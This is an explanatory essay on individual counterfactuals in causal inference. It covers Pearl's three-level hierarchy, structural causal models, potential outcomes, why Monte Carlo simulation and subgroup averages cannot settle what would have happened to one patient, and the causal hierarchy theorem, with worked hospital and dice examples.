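# What would have happened to this person? Individual counterfactuals, population simulation and the need for causal models

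## What is being asked when we ask what would have happened to one person?

A counterfactual question about a person asks what would have happened to them if one thing had been different. For example, a family may ask whether a patient would still be alive if he had refused a treatment. Civil courts ask the same kind of question when they apply the "but for" test. As Pearl (2019) describes it in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, a defendant is responsible for an injury under this test if it would probably not have happened without the defendant's action. In both cases, the action is in the past and the outcome is known.

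Questions about what would have happened to one person are easy to confuse with questions about how a treatment works across a population. The computer scientist Judea Pearl drew the distinction in the form that most of causal inference now uses. For a treatment for a serious illness, we can ask two questions about a population: how the people who receive it fare, and how people would fare if everyone received it. We can also ask whether a particular patient who received it and died would have lived without it.

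We can answer the first question from hospital records by counting the deaths among patients who received the treatment. Pearl writes the result as P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among people observed to receive treatment x. He calls this level association, or seeing.

The second question is about what would happen if we changed who receives the treatment. The people who receive it now may be unusually ill or rich, or have a cautious doctor, so their outcomes may differ from what would happen if everyone had it. Pearl writes the distribution of outcomes under such a change as P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x from outside instead of finding it at x. This is the interventional distribution, and the question belongs to the level called intervention, or doing. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie contrast seeing smoke, which is a sign of fire,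 with making smoke, which is not.

For the third question Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′), which is the probability that the outcome would have been y had the treatment been x, given that the treatment was in fact x′ and the outcome y′. (Other texts put the primes on the hypothetical values.) For the dead patient, x′ and y′ stand for "treated" and "died", and x and y for "untreated" and "survived". The expression combines the actual treatment with a hypothetical one that is incompatible with it. This is the counterfactual level, the third of the three levels that make up the ladder of causation. Pearl usually illustrates the difference between the second and third levels with a headache, an example that *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) repeats. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a second-level question, while "My headache has gone; was it the aspirin?" is a third-level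 question.

### A hospital in two equations

The differences between the three questions are clearest in a case simple enough that we can answer all of them. A structural causal model consists of a set of equations and a probability distribution over noise terms. There is one equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and a noise term. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, suggest thinking of the model as a computer program that starts from random inputs and generates the data line by line.

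For example, in an invented hospital, X is 1 if a patient receives the treatment and 0 if not. Y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not.

X := 1 if U_X ≥ 6, otherwise 0

Y := 1 if U_Y ≥ 8 + X, otherwise 0

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, as in a line of code, and not the reverse. Ordinary algebra would let us rearrange the second equation so that treatment seemed to depend on death. Pearl remarks that a few decades ago scientists had no equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

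The noise terms U_X and U_Y stand for whatever the model leaves out that still affects X and Y. Despite the name, they need not be erratic. In this hospital both equal the severity of the illness, a whole number from 1 to 10, with each value equally common. Doctors can judge severity at the bedside, but nobody records it. They treat everyone whose severity is 6 or above. Untreated patients die if their severity is 8 or above, and treated patients die only if it is 9 or above.

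(Definitions differ on one point. Hardt and Recht require the noise terms to be independent of one another, while Pearl's general definition lets them depend on each other. They do here, because the same severity drives both the doctors' choice and the patient's fate.)

Patients at five of the ten severities receive treatment, and those at two of these five die, so 40 per cent of treated patients die. No untreated patients die, so the treatment looks deadly from the records alone.

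To find out what would happen if everyone received the treatment, we replace the first equation with X := 1 and leave the others unchanged. In a structural causal model, this replacement is called an intervention. Deaths come to 20 per cent, compared with 30 per cent under X := 0. So the treatment saves one patient in ten, and it looked lethal only because the doctors gave it to the sickest.

All this assumes that the second equation, for Y, still holds after we change the first. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that it may not, because administering a treatment can change how patients behave or how people measure the outcome.

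As for the patient who received the treatment and died, his severity must have been 9 or 10. At either value he would have died untreated as well. The probability that he would have lived without the treatment is zero, a figure that neither the 40 per cent nor the 20 per cent would lead anyone to guess. (The general procedure for such calculations has three steps and needs its own explanation.)

### Why a setting of the noise terms stands for a person

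Once severity has a value, the two equations determine whether the patient receives the treatment, whether he dies, and whether he would die under the other choice. One setting of all the noise terms is therefore called a unit, and it represents one person.

The model has only two variables, so its noise terms must represent everything else about the patient that affects those variables, including his age, his genes and which doctor was on duty. Two patients with the same setting would receive the same treatment and have the same outcome under any intervention, so they are identical within the model. Ten settings is very coarse, and a serious model would need far more.

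A unit does not have to be a person. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) lists laboratory equipment, households and plots of land as units. Hardt and Recht use the example of a commuter choosing between two routes, where each morning is a separate unit because the traffic differs. By the same reasoning, a man who takes a pill in March and again in June counts as two units.

The third-level formula contains a probability because of the distinction between a person and a unit. For a single known unit, the outcome under a given treatment is one definite value. An observer who knows only "treated, died" cannot tell severity 9 from severity 10, so the formula averages over the units that remain possible. In this hospital, both severities give the same counterfactual outcome. In other cases, the possible units can have different outcomes, which makes the probability fall between 0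 and 1 even though each unit's outcome is fixed.

### Only one outcome is ever on record

A potential outcome is the outcome a unit would have under a given treatment, whether or not it received that treatment. Each patient u in the hospital has two potential outcomes, Y_1(u) with treatment and Y_0(u) without it. Because the hospital is invented, we can show both.

| Severity | Received treatment? | Outcome if treated | Outcome if untreated | What the records show |
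|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | No | Lives | Lives | If treated: ? If untreated: lives |
| 6–7 | Yes | Lives | Lives | If treated: lives. If untreated: ? |
| 8 | Yes | Lives | Dies | If treated: lives. If untreated: ? |
| 9–10 | Yes | Dies | Dies | If treated: dies. If untreated: ? |

We can observe each patient's outcome with the treatment or without it, but not both. The treatment saved the life of a patient with severity 8, while a patient with severity 7 would have survived without it, yet their records are identical.

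Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that unit. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He emphasized the word *observe*, because we may still know something about the missing value, and he described two ways to learn about it. One is to assume that the unit stays the same over time. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off feels sure they have seen both outcomes, and they are probably right, provided the light was not already flickering by itself. The other is to estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on one.

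The dead patient cannot go back and try the other option, and the average is little help to his family because it is not about him. A larger sample would not solve the problem, as Pearl shows in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*. His example is a man called Joe, who took a treatment and died. Asking what percentage of all the people who died under treatment would have recovered without it raises the same difficulty, however large the sample, because none of those people went without the treatment.

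Statisticians in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin start from potential outcomes, whereas Pearl derives them from the equations. In *Challenges in Statistics*, Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) write a unit's potential outcome under treatment w as the value the outcome equation gives when we set the treatment to w and leave that unit's noise term unchanged. In the hospital example, Y_1(u) is 1 when severity is at least 9, and Y_0(u) is 1 when it is at least 8.

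The two notations differ in which assumptions the user has to add. Someone who starts from potential outcomes must assume that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment actually received, which requires "the treatment" to mean one definite thing. Obesity is the textbook example of a treatment that fails this requirement, since people become or stop being obese in many ways. The user must also assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is false of vaccines. Hardt and Recht observe that both assumptions hold automatically for potential outcomes derived from a structural causal model whose units match. But writing such a model means specifying more. In the hospital example, the first equation has to state how the doctors choose whom to treat, which the two columns of potential outcomes leave out.

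### Three things that go by the name "counterfactual"

The word has spread well beyond the third level, and a good deal of confusion comes from that.

The word "counterfactual" is sometimes used loosely for a forecast under a hypothetical policy. For example, a health ministry may want to know how many deaths to expect next year if every hospital adopts the treatment. This is an interventional question, written P(y | do(x)), and it isn't contrary to fact because next year has not happened yet. The loose usage is common even among careful writers. Wang and colleagues, who separate interventional from counterfactual questions, also speak of predicting "counterfactual outcomes under hypothetical interventions".

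Sometimes it refers to the average treatment effect, the mean of Y_1 − Y_0 over a population. The label is understandable, because each person contributes a difference between two outcomes, one of which never happened. But as Holland stressed, the mean of a difference is the difference of two means, and each mean concerns a single intervention. In the hospital, the effect is 20 per cent minus 30 per cent, and a trial could estimate it without observing both outcomes for anyone.

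*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) turns this into a test. A quantity belongs to the second level if the separate distributions of Y_1 and Y_0 are enough to compute it, and to the third if it depends on how Y_1 and Y_0 are paired within the same person.

The average effect among those who actually received the treatment is a borderline case. Of the hospital's treated patients, 40 per cent died and 60 per cent would have died untreated. The second figure combines a real treatment with a hypothetical one, so in Pearl's notation it looks like a third-level quantity, but Wu and Wang place it on the second level. The disagreement seems to be almost entirely about classification, since the choice of level does not change which data are needed to find the number. On either level it is an average, and it takes no account of whether a given patient lived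 or died.

The remaining question is retrospective and concerns a known case. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with an example from a textbook by Jonas Peters and co-authors. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. You call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is worth as much as calling tails, so the interventional effect of one call over the other is zero. But on this flip, given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000. From here on, "counterfactual" without qualification means a question of this kind.

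### What each level requires

The coin is an easy case because everyone takes for granted that the call does not influence how the coin lands. If the person tossing could control the coin and wanted you to lose, calling tails would not have helped. The answer depends on how the toss works, and Pearl ranks the three levels by how much knowledge of the mechanism each one needs.

A joint distribution, which lists how often each combination of values occurs, is enough to answer questions about association. In the hospital, half of all patients go untreated and live, 30 per cent receive the treatment and live, and 20 per cent receive it and die. Dividing the 20 per cent who die by the 50 per cent who are treated gives the 40 per cent death rate among treated patients.

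Predicting the effect of an intervention also requires knowing which variables influence which, and whether something unrecorded influences several of them. A second hospital could have exactly the same records as the first if its doctors decided whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the treatment killed 40 per cent of those who took it while nobody died without it. Yet if everyone were treated, 40 per cent would die at the second hospital and 20 per cent at the first. A randomised trial reveals the treatment's effect by replacing the doctors' judgement with a coin toss. If the right variables are recorded, a causal diagram can sometimes be used to work out the effect without a trial.

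Counterfactuals also need some information about the functions or about the distribution of the noise terms. A trial in the first hospital would find that 20 per cent of patients die with the treatment and 30 per cent die without it. It would not show whether the people who die with the treatment are the same people who would die without it, and two very small models are enough to prove that no trial could.

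"Some information" can mean less than a full set of structural equations. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a two-page note by Pearl, requires structural equations "or properties of such models", and one property is sometimes enough. Suppose a pharmacologist could establish that this treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Then a patient who took it and died would have died anyway, and we could tell his family so without writing down an equation or guessing how severe his illness was. The trial's two percentages are consistent with that property but do not establish it, so the pharmacologist would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the drug acts in the body.

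## What can a Monte Carlo simulation tell us, and where does it stop?

A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a probability by running a random model many times and counting the results. To simulate an intervention in a structural causal model, we draw a value for every noise term from its distribution in the population, set the treatment to the value we want to study, and compute the outcome from the remaining equations. We repeat this thousands of times with new draws and count how often each outcome occurs.

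For the invented hospital, a program would pick a severity at random, set X to 1, and record whether the patient dies. Over many runs, the share of deaths would settle near the 20 per cent we worked out by hand. Simulation saves no effort with only ten severities, but a model with dozens of noise terms has too many combinations to list by hand.

The estimates vary slightly from one batch of runs to the next because the random numbers differ. If the true probability is p and the program makes n independent runs, the typical size of this error is √(p(1−p)/n), which statisticians call the Monte Carlo standard error. It is largest when p is 1/2, in which case 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.005, or half a percentage point. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Researchers often don't report the standard error. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017)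 reviewed a single volume of one medical statistics journal and found 93 simulation studies that did not mention it.

Epidemiologists use simulations of this kind to study treatments that continue for years. *gfoRmula* (McGrath, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a software package for doing this, with HIV treatment as an example. A patient's CD4 cell count, a measure of immune function, affects both his later treatment and his risk of death, and the treatment in turn changes the count. The package first fits statistical models to the records to estimate how the count and the risk depend on a patient's history. It then simulates patients through time, setting each one's treatment to what the strategy under study prescribes, and averages the outcomes to estimate what the risk of death would have been if everyone in the study population had followed that strategy.

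### An intervention already requires causal knowledge

The standard error measures only the random error from using a finite number of runs, so a simulation with a tiny standard error can still be badly wrong. Suppose a simulator is fitted only to the hospital's records of who received the treatment and who died. If we use it to estimate the death rate if everyone had the treatment, it gives 40 per cent, the rate among patients who actually received it. This is twice the correct figure, because the simulator can only reproduce the association in the records. Running it a million times would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

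Recording severity, which influences both the treatment and the outcome, would help but would not be enough. The doctors never treat mild cases, so the records contain no evidence of how those patients would respond to treatment. The HIV simulations also depend on causal knowledge. McGrath and colleagues explain that their estimates are correct only under untestable assumptions, including that researchers have measured enough of the factors that affect both treatment and outcome.

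Even a simulator that gets all of this right, and gives the correct interventional distribution, can fail to answer a question about one person.

### A die game with two dealers

The computer scientist James Koppel illustrates the problem with a die game. A player guesses a number from 1 to 6, the dealer rolls a die, and the player wins if the guess is within one of the roll. A guess of 6 wins on a 5 or 6, which is 1/3 of the time. A guess of 2 wins on 1, 2 or 3, and a guess of 4 wins on 3, 4 or 5, so each wins 1/2 of the time. We could estimate these probabilities as accurately as we like by simulating enough rolls.

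Now she guesses 2 and loses. The die must have shown 4, 5 or 6, with equal probability. With the same roll, a guess of 4 would have won on 4 or 5 and lost on 6, so the probability that she would have won with 4 is 2/3. A simulation of guessing 4 gives 1/2 because it includes rolls of 1, 2 and 3, which her loss rules out. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with the numbers 0 to 6, where the gap is wider. In that version, a player who guessed 1 and lost would have won with 4 with probability 3/4, although a guess of 4 wins only 3/7 of all rounds.

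The answer of 2/3 assumes that the dealer would have rolled the same number whatever she guessed. Suppose another dealer rolls with his left hand when the guess is 3 or lower and with his right hand when it is higher. Both hands roll fairly. If she had guessed 4, he would have rolled with his right hand instead of his left, and the result would have been independent of the roll she saw. The probability that 4 would have won is therefore 1/2, even given that she lost.

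The casino keeps a log of every guess, roll and result. With either dealer, each number comes up a sixth of the time whatever the guess, and one round doesn't affect the next. Even if we told players to guess 2 all night, or to guess at random, the two dealers' logs would follow the same pattern.

| | Dealer who would have rolled the same number | Dealer who changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| How often each number comes up, for any guess | 1/6 | 1/6 |
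| How often a guess of 2 wins | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How often a guess of 4 wins | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that 4 would have won, after a guess of 2 lost | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A camera on the dealer's hands could expose the one who switches, but only by showing how the roll comes about, which the logs don't record. Trial patients are in the same position as the players, since each contributes one treatment and one outcome.

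### More runs

More runs make a Monte Carlo estimate more precise, but they don't change which quantity it estimates. Raising the number of runs from 10,000 to a million cuts the largest possible standard error from 0.005 to 0.0005. That could be useful to a casino setting its odds, or to a health ministry. But it doesn't help the player who guessed 2 and lost, because the extra runs only bring the estimate closer to 1/2, and the answer at the first dealer's table is 2/3.

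In an agent-based model, each simulated person, or agent, follows a set of rules. Researchers can run the model once as a control, change one condition, and run it again on the same agents. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* says this may bypass Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference, since each agent goes through both conditions.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, we can read off both outcomes for every agent. But those outcomes follow from the programmer's rules, while a real patient's depend on his body. A programmer could write the die game for either dealer. Both programs would match the casino's logs and show how each simulated player would do with a 2 and with a 4, but they would give different answers for how often a player who loses with 2 would have won with 4. Also, if the two runs draw separate random numbers, an agent can die in one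 and survive in the other by luck alone, and reusing the same numbers adds further assumptions.

### Narrower subgroups

We could also simulate only people who resemble the person we are asking about. For the patient who died, the program might draw only men of his age with his diagnosis and compare their outcomes with and without the treatment. The average difference among people who share the same recorded features, x, is the conditional average treatment effect, E[Y_1 − Y_0 | x]. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes it as the most detailed summary of average effects that those features can support.

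This average is a good guide for choosing a treatment in advance. In an example from *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), 49 per cent of patients like this one recover with a treatment and 21 per cent without it. The effect is positive, so the doctor should treat. Treating every group with a positive average effect, and no others, leads to more recoveries than any other rule that uses the same information.

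However, an average can conceal opposite effects. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a trial in which 10 per cent of patients die with a drug and 10 per cent die without it. The drug may not affect anyone's survival, or it may save a tenth of the patients and kill another tenth. The difference might not matter to a policymaker who counts deaths, but it would matter a great deal to a patient considering the drug because it also relieves pain, and to the family of someone who took it and died.

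Dividing people by more of their features doesn't necessarily reveal these differences. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) presents a model in which the effect on each person is 1 + x + z, where x is a recorded feature and z an unrecorded one. In one version, z averages −x among people with the same x, so the average effect is 1 in every such subgroup. Yet z varies so much that the effect is negative for about 36 per cent of the people in each subgroup.

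When Vegetabile simulated 1,000 data sets from nearly the same model, the estimated subgroup averages were very close to the true ones, with a mean squared error of about 0.01. The problem is therefore not poor estimation. In a further test where the unrecorded feature also influenced who received the treatment, the error rose to 5.7, so even the estimated subgroup averages were badly wrong.

Everyone also belongs to many subgroups, whose average effects can conflict. In another of Vegetabile's examples, a randomised experiment, the average effect is x₁² + 1 among people who share a value x₁ of one feature, and 3 − x₂² among people who share a value x₂ of another. Someone with a value of 2 on both belongs to one group that gains 5 points on average and another that loses 1 point. Among people who match this person on both features, the average gain is 2 points. The effect on this person may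 still differ, because it also depends on a third, unrecorded feature.

If we kept adding features until the subgroup contained only him, we would have nobody to compare him with. In *Causes of Effects*, Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) call experiments on fine-grained groups "fundamentally inadequate" for questions about individuals, because no one can go through both options. Some informative features also appear only after treatment. In one of their examples, a drug causes acute inflammation in some people. Knowing that a patient would react this way would change the estimate of his benefit, but nobody can find out until he takes the drug.

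A subgroup average gives the right answer for an individual when the recorded features determine what would happen under both options. Severity would do this in the invented hospital if anyone recorded it. In the die game, nothing the casino records before the roll predicts the number.

### Keeping only the runs that match what happened

Choosing a subgroup by features such as age and diagnosis doesn't use the fact that the patient died. We can use that fact by discarding every simulated run that doesn't match what happened, a method called rejection sampling. In the die game, we would simulate many guesses of 2 and discard the wins. The remaining rolls are 4, 5 and 6 in roughly equal numbers, which is exactly what we can infer about the die from her loss.

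The simulation can go wrong at the next step. If the program now changes the guess to 4 and rolls again, she wins half the time, just as if we knew nothing about her loss, because the new roll can be a 1, 2 or 3. The same mistake in the hospital example would mislead the dead patient's family. Keeping only the simulated patients who received the treatment and died leaves severities 9 and 10, and at either severity he would have died without the treatment too. But if the program draws new severities and withholds the treatment, 70 per cent survive, and the family would wrongly conclude that he would probably have lived.

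Tavares and colleagues designed a programming language that avoids this mistake by applying the change to the same random draw that passed the filter. The roll stays at 4, 5 or 6 while the guess changes to 4, which gives 2/3. More generally, we predict an intervention by drawing the noise terms from their distribution in the population, but to answer a counterfactual we first update that distribution on the evidence (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023, *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*).

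For the dealer who changes hands, though, a fresh roll gives the correct answer, because a guess of 4 would have led to a different roll. We are assuming he was the dealer if we redraw the number, and that the other one was if we keep it. The program runs either way, so we have to choose using what we know about the game.

We make a different error if we reverse the steps, changing the action first and then keeping the runs that match what we saw. The error is obvious in the die game, where we would simulate guesses of 4, keep only the losses, and conclude that 4 never wins. It is easier to miss with medical symptoms. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, Pearl points out that a physician usually wants to know the effect of a treatment on a patient she has already examined, and that the treatment may affect some of the symptoms she found.

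For example, suppose a clinic decides by coin toss who receives a drug. A fifth of its patients have a severe infection, which always causes a fever and is fatal without the drug. The others have a mild infection, which causes neither fever nor death. The drug cures the severe infection without removing the fever, and it gives a fever to a quarter of the patients with the mild one. A patient on the drug has a fever and recovers, and his physician wonders whether he would have died without the drug. She simulates patients who don't receive the drug and keeps those who have a fever. All of them have the severe infection and die, so she concludes that the drug certainly saved his life.

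But of every 100 patients who take the drug, 20 have a fever because of a severe infection and 20 have one because of the drug. The probability that he would have died without it is therefore only 1/2. The physician matched his fever but not its possible causes, because without the drug only a severe infection produces a fever. Pearl explains that the intervention changes the context but not the equations that produce it. To get the right answer, the physician has to work out which infection he might have while her model still has him on the drug, before removing the drug.

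## Why can two models agree on every experiment and disagree about one patient?

Pearl's proof uses a clinical trial with a very plain result. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, he imagines a randomised trial so large that sampling error no longer matters. Half of the treated patients die, and so do half of the untreated ones. Joe, from the first section, is one of the treated patients who died. Let Q be the probability that he would have recovered without the treatment. (Q is an example of the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the treatment, among units that had both.)

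As with Mueller and Pearl's drug trial, equal death rates don't show that the treatment did nothing. The treatment may have had no effect on Joe, or it may have killed him and every other treated patient who died.

### Two models of Joe's trial

Let X be 1 if a patient receives the treatment and Y be 1 if the patient dies. Both of Pearl's models have two noise terms, U_1 and U_2, which are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. U_1 determines who receives the treatment, as randomisation does in a trial. U_2 represents something unrecorded about the patient, such as a gene.

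Model 1:

X := U_1

Y := U_2

Model 2:

X := U_1

Y := X·U_2 + (1 − X)(1 − U_2)

In model 1, X doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so the treatment affects nobody. Patients with the gene die and the others live. In model 2, the equation for Y reduces to Y = U_2 for treated patients and to Y = 1 − U_2 for untreated ones. Patients with the gene die if treated and live if untreated, and the reverse is true for patients without it. The treatment therefore changes whether each patient lives or dies.

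The two coins can land in four ways, each with probability 1/4.

| U_1 | U_2 | Treated? | Outcome in model 1 | Outcome in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | Lives | Dies |
| 0 | 1 | No | Dies | Lives |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Lives | Lives |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Dies | Dies |

In both models, half the patients are treated and half are not, and half of each group dies, so the two models would produce the same patient records.

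Experiments would give the same results too. If we treat everyone, Y equals U_2 in both models and half the patients die. If we treat nobody, Y equals U_2 in model 1 and 1 − U_2 in model 2, but half still die in both. The only other variable we could set is the outcome, and that doesn't affect who gets treated in either model.

Joe was treated and died, so he belongs in the last row, where both noise terms are 1. To find out what would have happened without the treatment, we set X to 0 and leave U_2 at 1. He still dies in model 1, so Q is 0, but he lives in model 2, so Q is 1.

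Pearl concluded from this that causal Bayesian networks are not enough to answer counterfactual questions about individuals. These simpler causal models store the probability of each variable given its direct causes, instead of an equation with a noise term. For Joe's trial, the network would consist of two unconnected variables, each with probability 1/2. It would predict every experiment correctly. But it contains no U_2, so we could not use Joe's death to infer anything about him that would carry over to the case where he goes untreated.

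The models predict the same results for every experiment that involves only X and Y. If U_2 were a gene we could test for, we could split the trial's participants by whether they carried it. Model 1 predicts that all the carriers would die in both arms, while model 2 predicts that all the treated carriers would die and all the untreated ones would live. Until someone can measure U_2, or something closely related to it, the trial cannot distinguish the models.

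### What the trial leaves undetermined

Pearl's models are two extremes, and many others fit the same trial. We can describe them all by sorting patients into response types, classes of people who share the same potential outcomes. With one treatment and two outcomes, there are four types: those who die either way, those who live either way, those who die only if treated, and those who die only if untreated.

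Let h be the share of patients who die only if treated. Because the trial is randomised and very large, both arms contain the same mix of types. The patients who die in the treated arm are those who die either way and those who die only if treated. Together they make up 1/2 of the arm, so the share who die either way is 1/2 − h.

The deaths in the untreated arm also add up to 1/2, and they come from those who die either way and those who die only if untreated. The share who die only if untreated must therefore also be h, which leaves 1/2 − h for those who live either way.

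| | Would live if untreated | Would die if untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would die if treated | h | 1/2 − h | 1/2 |
| Would live if treated | 1/2 − h | h | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The trial gives the totals in the margins of this table but not the four numbers inside it. Joe is in the top row because he died with the treatment. The share of people in that row who would have lived without the treatment is h divided by 1/2, so Q = 2h.

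The trial results are consistent with any value of h from 0 to 1/2, and so with any value of Q from 0 to 1. Model 1 has h = 0 and model 2 has h = 1/2. If a quarter of patients belong to each type, h is 1/4 and half of the treated patients who died would have survived without the treatment.

The same reasoning applies when the two death rates differ. The death rate with treatment minus the death rate without it equals the share of patients who die only if treated minus the share who die only if untreated. A trial therefore measures the difference between harm and benefit, but not the size of either. In the invented hospital, where 20 per cent would die with the treatment and 30 per cent without it, the treatment saves 10 per cent of patients and kills nobody. A trial would give the same result if it saved 30 per cent and killed 20 per cent.

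The same problem arises with outcomes that vary by degree. In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) describes a randomised trial of different doses of a drug, with a health score as the outcome. The average score is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6, and the scores at each dose form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored only 5, 2.8 points below the average for that dose. What would she have scored on a dose of 6?

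In one of De Lara's models, a patient's noise term adds the same amount to the score at every dose. Alice would again have been 2.8 points below average, with a score of 6.9. In another, the noise term changes sign at doses above 5, so she would have been 2.8 points above average and scored 12.6. Since a bell curve is symmetrical, changing the sign of everyone's noise term doesn't change the distribution of scores, so both models fit the trial perfectly. In a third model, the noise at one dose is correlated with the noise at another but not determined by it, so Alice's score on the higher dose is uncertain, with an average of about 8.0.

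These models differ only in their coupling, the rule that pairs a unit's outcome under one action with its outcome under another. Most people would probably find the first coupling more natural, because a patient who does badly on one dose often has some weakness that would also matter on the next. That belief is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the trial.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Joe's trial is typical, despite its tidy numbers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the causal hierarchy theorem: the answers at one level of Pearl's ladder typically do not settle the answers at the next.

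Suppose we know the correct answer to every question about interventions in some system. The counterfactual level "collapses" to the interventional level if all structural causal models that give those answers, for the same observed variables, also agree on every counterfactual question. We could then use any of these models to find out what would have happened to Joe, even if its equations were wrong.

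An experiment can sometimes determine what would have happened to an individual. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which X is a coin flip and Y := X. If X is treatment and Y is death, everyone who receives the treatment dies and everyone else lives. A trial with that result leaves only one possible response type, dying if treated and living if not, so we would know that a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment.

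But according to the theorem, collapse almost never happens, in the technical sense that the models for which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero. If we chose a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of choosing a model with such a collapse would be 0. If we pick a number at random between 0 and 1, the probability that it is exactly 1/2 is also 0, although 1/2 is in the range.

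The proof for the upper two levels changes a model slightly, in a way that no experiment can detect. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give an example that fits Joe's trial. They begin with a population in which half the people die either way and half live either way, as in model 1. They then change a small share ε from each half, so that those from the first half die only if treated and those from the second half die only if untreated. In the response-type table, h rises from 0 to ε and the totals stay the same. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same idea to alter models in general, by swapping some potential outcomes between two settings of the noise terms with a small probability.

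The result is stronger for the lower two levels. Interventions *never* collapse to association, because for every model there is another with the same records but different experimental results. The two hospitals in the first section were such a pair.

The phrase "almost never" describes the space of all possible models. Real mechanisms aren't drawn at random from that space, so exceptions can still be common in practice. A working light switch, for example, is an exception, or very close to one.

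The theorem is also about whether experiments settle counterfactual answers *exactly*. In the second hospital, the treatment killed 40 per cent of those who took it, and nobody died without it. All the treated patients who died would therefore have lived without the treatment, and a trial is enough to show this. Now suppose that 1 per cent of patients die without the treatment. At most 1 per cent would then die either way, so the treatment caused at least 39 of every 40 deaths among treated patients. The trial no longer fixes Q exactly, but Q must lie between 97.5 and 100 per cent, which would be precise enough for most families and courts.

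One of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples shows how small the disagreement can be. They start with a model of a drug, a symptom and survival, and move a probability of 0.005 from each of two noise settings to two new ones. The results of all observations and experiments stay the same, but the probability that a patient would survive both with the symptom induced and with it prevented rises by 0.005. That is enough to prevent collapse, though it would hardly matter to a doctor. In Joe's trial, by contrast, the disagreement covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

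Ibeling and Icard proved a companion result about whether we could ever find out that we were in an exceptional case. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests keeps the risk of wrongly confirming it below a fixed limit and, if it is true, becomes certain to confirm it as the data grow. Even if researchers could run every conceivable experiment, no assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual answers in general from experimental results is verifiable. The same is true of any assumption strong enough to yield the probability of necessity from those results.

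In the second hospital, for example, the answer is exact only if the death rate without treatment is zero. Even if a million untreated patients all lived, the true rate could still be one in ten million.

### Questions that the theorem leaves open

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that we cannot get all counterfactual answers from experiments alone, but they warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that such inferences are impossible. We may still be able to get particular answers from experiments, and we can get others once we add an assumption.

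For example, we can sometimes work out how people who received a treatment would have fared on average without it. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) mentions an algebraic trick that does this whenever there are only two options. It gives us the first hospital's figure without using the equations. A trial would show that 30 per cent of all patients die if nobody receives the treatment, and the records show that the half whom the doctors leave untreated all live. The deaths must therefore all come from the other half, so 60 per cent of the treated patients would have died untreated.

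The trick doesn't work for Joe, because we want to use the fact that he died. Half of the treated patients in his trial would have died untreated, but the treated patients include both people who died, like Joe, and people who lived. If none of those who died would have recovered untreated, then none of those who lived would have died untreated. If all of those who died would have recovered untreated, then all of those who lived would have died. Both cases fit the trial, because it gives us only one equation for these two unknown proportions.

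Shpitser and Pearl developed a general procedure for sorting these cases. A researcher supplies a counterfactual question and a causal diagram, whose arrows show which variables may influence others. The procedure either expresses the answer in terms of experimental results or establishes that experiments and the diagram cannot determine it. A diagram can help because each missing arrow rules out some models. In Joe's case, the diagram has only an arrow from treatment to death. An arrow permits an effect but doesn't require one, so the diagram rules out neither model 1 nor model 2.

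Stronger assumptions can settle his case. A common one, called monotonicity or "no harm", is that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. The pharmacologist in the first section hoped to establish this property, which makes both h and Q equal to 0. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which compares studies that a researcher might add to existing data, lists this condition among the candidates but labels it an assumption because no trial can measure it.

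In Joe's trial, the opposite assumption leads to the same answer. Suppose the treatment never *saves* anyone. Then the share who die only if untreated is 0, and since that share equals h, Q is again 0. The treatment could therefore have killed Joe only if it also saved someone else, because if it works in the same direction for everybody, the trial implies that it had no effect on anybody.

If no such assumption is believable, we may still be able to narrow the range for Q, for instance by combining trial data with records of patients whose treatment was not randomized.

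### Is a question meaningless if no trial can answer it?

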